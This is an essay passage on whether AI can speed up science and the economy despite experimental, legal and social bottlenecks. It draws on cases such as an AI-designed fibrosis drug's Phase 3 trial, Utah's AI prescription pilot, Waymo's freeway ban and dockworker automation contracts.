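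Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects with a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance in a case that kept out draughts. Early evidence for general relativity came from a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which took long, precise telescope observations to detect. titotal thinks an AI could have found the laws of physics from these experiments much faster than people did, but would still have needed the experiments.

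titotal is right about the apple, though Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration, not that the AI would be sure of it. The example is also a poor guide to real AI, which starts with the whole scientific literature and huge archives of measurements. AlphaFold and the AI weather models are better evidence. Both got far more out of existing records than many experts expected, which supports Yudkowsky. But both had decades of measurements of exactly the thing they were to predict, and for ageing or new particles no such archive exists.

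### Can anyone be confident that there is no way round?

A LessWrong commenter makes a different argument, which does not depend on any particular method. The commenter asked how anyone could be confident that Amodei's bottlenecks are unavoidable.

Simple probability shows when this argument is strong. If researchers have 20 independent ideas for avoiding a bottleneck and each has a 10% chance of working, the chance that all of them fail is

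$$0.9^{20}\approx 12\%$$

AI could produce thousands of ideas, and if they were independent, they would be very unlikely to all fail. But ideas often fail for the same reason. If 20 ideas all require a certain cell to divide faster, and there is a 90% chance that it can't, the chance that they all fail is at least 90%, and adding more ideas of the same kind would not bring it below 90%. Having many ideas therefore helps most with bottlenecks that people could attack in many unrelated ways, and least with those that follow from a single physical law.

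Doubt about whether a bottleneck is permanent also gives little basis for predicting when it will ease. Amodei expects many limits to weaken over time, so he and the commenter disagree mostly about what could happen in five to ten years. *Think Twice* holds that nobody can be highly confident either that a superintelligence would achieve indefinite lifespans or that it would not.

In the ten-year project, a sceptic who insists on a limit of 1.67 would have to show why no other method could answer the question with less than six years of waiting. Kelly has not done this for ageing. An optimist who expects a factor of ten would have to name a method that needs only one year, including the time to develop and check it, which neither Yudkowsky nor the commenter has done.

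## Legal and social limits

A law, a contract or a customer's preference can require a slow step even when a better technique would make it unnecessary. Bakers needed a new mixer to adopt the Chorleywood process, but they didn't need anyone's permission. A company that wants to sell a new drug or unload ships without dockworkers needs someone else to agree, however good its technique is.

In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang give the example of London Underground drivers, who earn close to twice the national median even though technology that could wholly or partly replace them has existed for decades.

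Amodei's case for routing around bottlenecks assumes that AI stays within the law. In his essay, he treats AI that breaks laws or harms people to get results as a risk of AI rather than a benefit. He suggests lawful ways around human constraints, such as helping to create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy.

### Four lawful ways round

A company restricted by a rule in a law or contract can persuade lawmakers or the other party to change it. It can move to a place with different rules. It can meet the rule's purpose more easily, for example by convincing a regulator that a faster test protects people equally well. Or it can sell a product the rule does not cover. Makers of very small electric aircraft do this in the United States, where a one-seat aircraft under 254 pounds needs neither a licensed pilot nor a safety certificate but may not fly over towns.

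| Way round | Main cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rule | Lobbying, compensation for those who lose, and any protection the old rule gave | About three months for a German gas law in 2022, about three years for a dockworkers' agreement in 1960 |
| Move elsewhere | A separate approval for the original market | Can start sooner, but the original market may open years later |
| Meet the purpose more cheaply | Evidence that the new method works as well | Two months for a Waymo software fix, 15 years for Europe to drop its rabbit test for fever |
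| Sell a product outside the rule | A less useful product | Only the time to design and build it |

These times come from individual cases, so they are a rough guide to what is typical. They depend less on the technology than on who has to agree and what they would lose.

### A drug that AI found

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug's target in the body and to design the molecule. Its researchers say on Springer Nature Communities that an early stage of the work took 13 months, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years.

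The final stage of testing is much more conventional. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in its Phase 3 trial had received a dose. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) calls the trial "surprisingly traditional". The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. The company's timetable allows 26 months to enrol patients, 13 months to finish treating them and get initial results, three months to prepare the application and six months for the regulator's decision. Approval would then come in September 2030, four years after the first dose. The trial's lead investigator expects three to four years if all goes well.

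The regulator's review takes only six months of the four years. Officials could save that time by using AI to read the application in a day, but the other three and a half years go into producing the evidence that the rules require.

A better drug could shorten that part without any change in the rules. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly

$$n\propto\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the drug's average effect and s is how much results vary between patients. If a drug had twice the effect, 80 patients would be as informative as 320. At the planned pace, Insilico could enrol them in six and a half months, and approval would take about 28 months instead of 48. Regulators might still ask for more patients in order to look for rare side effects.

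It is too early to say how strong rentosertib's effect is. Insilico Medicine reported that patients on the highest daily dose in an earlier trial could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, but that group had only 18 patients.

The company has also used regulatory differences between countries. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company decided to skip the intermediate Phase 2b trial and go directly to Phase 3 in China, with a separate Phase 2b/3 study for the United States. Chinese patients may therefore get the drug earlier, but approval in China will not allow the company to sell it in the United States.

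### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

A 2024 Utah law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular rules for individual businesses testing AI. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla Health 12 months to offer AI services that would otherwise break state licensing rules. The company may do only what its proposal describes, all other laws still apply, and its terms of service may not limit its liability if the AI's output harms someone.

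In a Utah pilot, Nolla's AI can issue new prescriptions for acne from a short list of creams and gels. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 after the AI has issued them, and then checks a weekly sample. The service began in October, so there are no results yet. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) mentions two other new AI pilots in the state, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy.

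The last stage removes most of the slow step because a physician checks only a weekly sample of prescriptions. If the sample covered 5% of prescriptions, for example, a physician could supervise 20 times as many patients as one who checked every prescription.

A record of 500 patients with no serious reactions would make a reaction rate above 0.6% unlikely, but it couldn't rule out a rate of one in 1,000. If a serious reaction occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none among n patients is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% for 500 patients when p is 0.6%. Such a record may be enough for acne creams that doctors have prescribed for decades. Making a rate above one in 10,000 equally unlikely would take about 30,000 patients, so loosening supervision in the same way would take much longer for drugs with rare but deadly side effects.

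### Driverless cars on freeways

In May 2026 several of Waymo's driverless cars drove into freeway construction zones. The company stopped its freeway rides, recalled nearly 4,000 cars and updated their software. Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reports that the rides started again after two months.

The fix was not good enough. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near San Francisco in November, and another appeared to try to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, and said the restriction would stay until the company showed it had corrected the problem. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed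 freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reported another recall on 21 November. By early December there was no news that the department had lifted the ban.

The order covers only California, so Waymo could legally have offered freeway rides elsewhere. But Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo also stopped them in other states, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the same software could make the same mistake. The company kept operating on city streets, where the ban does not apply, although some trips take longer without freeways.

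Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This overall figure does not show whether the cars are safe near people working on a closed road, which is what the department wants to know. The limit is partly technical because better software would probably end the ban, but Waymo also has to prove to people outside the company that the software works.

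### Cranes and contracts

In October 2024 dockworkers stopped work for three days at 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Rojas (2026), in *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts*, reports that the contract they won bans only cranes that need no people at all. Terminals can therefore still install cranes that do much of the work themselves. The contract runs until 30 September 2030.

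Moving elsewhere does not help much, because goods for Atlanta have to land at a port within reach of Atlanta. Importers could use other North American ports, but the goods would then have to travel farther by rail or road. Unions abroad also resist automation, as The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* describes.

Employers can try to buy a change in the contract. On the Pacific coast in 1960, after about three years of talks, shipping companies agreed to pay $29 million into a fund for dockworkers, who accepted labour-saving machinery in return. Such a deal is possible whenever automation saves more than the workers lose. It is harder when automation would eliminate every job, because the union would disappear and could no longer enforce the deal. The ILA, the union that led the 2024 strike, represents more than 85,000 dockworkers and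 has a strong reason to refuse such a deal.

### Sectors closed to change

The economist Eli Dourado argued in early 2023 that such obstacles would keep AI from doing much for productivity. He thinks land-use rules, permits and other institutional problems hold back growth in housing, energy, transport and health more than a lack of technology does. He observes that even the internet did not end American estate agents' hold on house sales. In medicine, he cites an estimate that the cost of clinical trials rose from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. That increase would raise the cost of a trial the size of rentosertib's from $3.2 million to $160 million.

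Ramani and Wang estimate that these four sectors make up over a third of American GDP. If a third of the economy stayed as it is and everything else became unlimited, GDP would rise by a factor of only 1.6 at σ = 0.3, or 3 at σ = 0.5, according to Jones and Tonetti's formula. This calculation overstates the obstacle, because hospitals can use AI to schedule operations, and architects can use it to draw plans, without asking a regulator.

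AI could also lengthen some delays. Ramani and Wang quote the journalist Callum Williams, who points out that a resident opposed to a new building can use AI to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which an official then has to answer. AI can help the official too, but if both sides produce more text for a hearing, it may take longer.

Their essay's legal argument has held up better than its claims about technology. The United States has barred airlines from flying at supersonic speed over land since 1973, and the president did not order the aviation regulator to repeal the ban until 2025. The essay also counts driverless cars among AI's failures, but Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week.

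Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect it to spread through high-stakes work over decades, and they think much of the caution is justified. They describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A hospital that waited for the outside check lost some time but avoided a bad product.

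### When rules change quickly

Governments can move fast when delay becomes expensive. Germany needed terminals to import liquefied gas after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In May its parliament passed a law that let authorities skip the usual environmental impact assessment for urgent terminals and gave the public less time to object. The first terminal opened that December, so building took longer than changing the law.

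Strong results can also speed up approval. Amodei points to the Covid-19 vaccines, and argues that many trials are slow because they test drugs that barely work. American regulators authorised the Pfizer vaccine in December 2020, less than five months after its final trial began. It prevented about 95% of cases, so 170 infections among some 43,000 volunteers were enough to show that it worked. Most drug trials could not finish so quickly even if the drugs were just as good. Covid infections appeared within weeks, but it can take a year to tell whether a treatment has slowed pulmonary fibrosis.

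Rivalry between states might put similar pressure on rules that slow AI down. Until now, bad regulation has usually slowed a country's growth too little for it to worry about falling behind its rivals. If one economy grows by 3% a year and another by 4%, the second gains only 5% on the first in five years. If the second grew by 30% a year instead, its size relative to the first would more than triple. Other governments would then have a strong reason to copy its rules. But this pressure would begin only after some country had achieved such growth, so it explains how rules might spread better than how the first country would change its own.

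The German case is also easier than most because nearly everyone needed gas and few people lost from the new law. Changing land-use rules would upset many homeowners, who vote, while many who would gain live elsewhere.

### Work that people want from people

Customers sometimes want a person even when no rule requires one. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, but people still prefer to watch humans play. Ramani and Wang think much of the economy is social in this way. Teachers motivate students as well as explain things, and doctors comfort patients as well as diagnose them.

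When the human is part of the product, replacing the human creates a different product. This is one reason Moll and Imas expect spending to shift away from automated goods.

People can easily mistake distrust of a new machine for a lasting preference for human work. Lifts that needed no operator existed by about 1900, but many buildings employed operators until after the Second World War, partly because passengers were afraid to ride alone. Hardly anyone misses the operators now. One way to tell distrust from a lasting preference is to ask whether customers would mind learning afterwards that a machine had done the work. Few would mind if the work was operating a lift or completing a tax form, but many would mind if it was writing a letter of condolence.

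Redesign can still reduce the human work around the part that people value. If AI writes a nurse's records, the nurse can spend more of the day with patients. But if patients want an hour of a nurse's company, the nurse still has to spend an hour with them.

### What the delays buy

Removing a legal delay also removes whatever it protected. Suppose a new treatment will save 1,000 lives a year if it works, but will kill 5,000 people in its first year if it turns out to be dangerous. A one-year trial would reveal which is true. Waiting saves lives on average if the probability of danger, p, satisfies

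$$5000\,p>1000\,(1-p)$$

which means that p is above about 17%. At 30%, skipping the trial would cost 800 lives on average, and at 5% the trial itself would cost 700.

AI could justify a shorter trial by predicting danger better before the trial starts, for example if it lowered p, the estimated probability of danger, from 30% to 5%. Regulators would need good reason to believe the prediction. They would have to see how often similar predictions had been right, and collecting that record also takes time.

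Delays that give people a say are harder to weigh this way. Residents near a proposed gas terminal may accept every estimate of its risks and still not want it there. In 2022, Germany gave such residents less time to object because it needed the gas, and better evidence about safety would not have made up for the lost chance to object.
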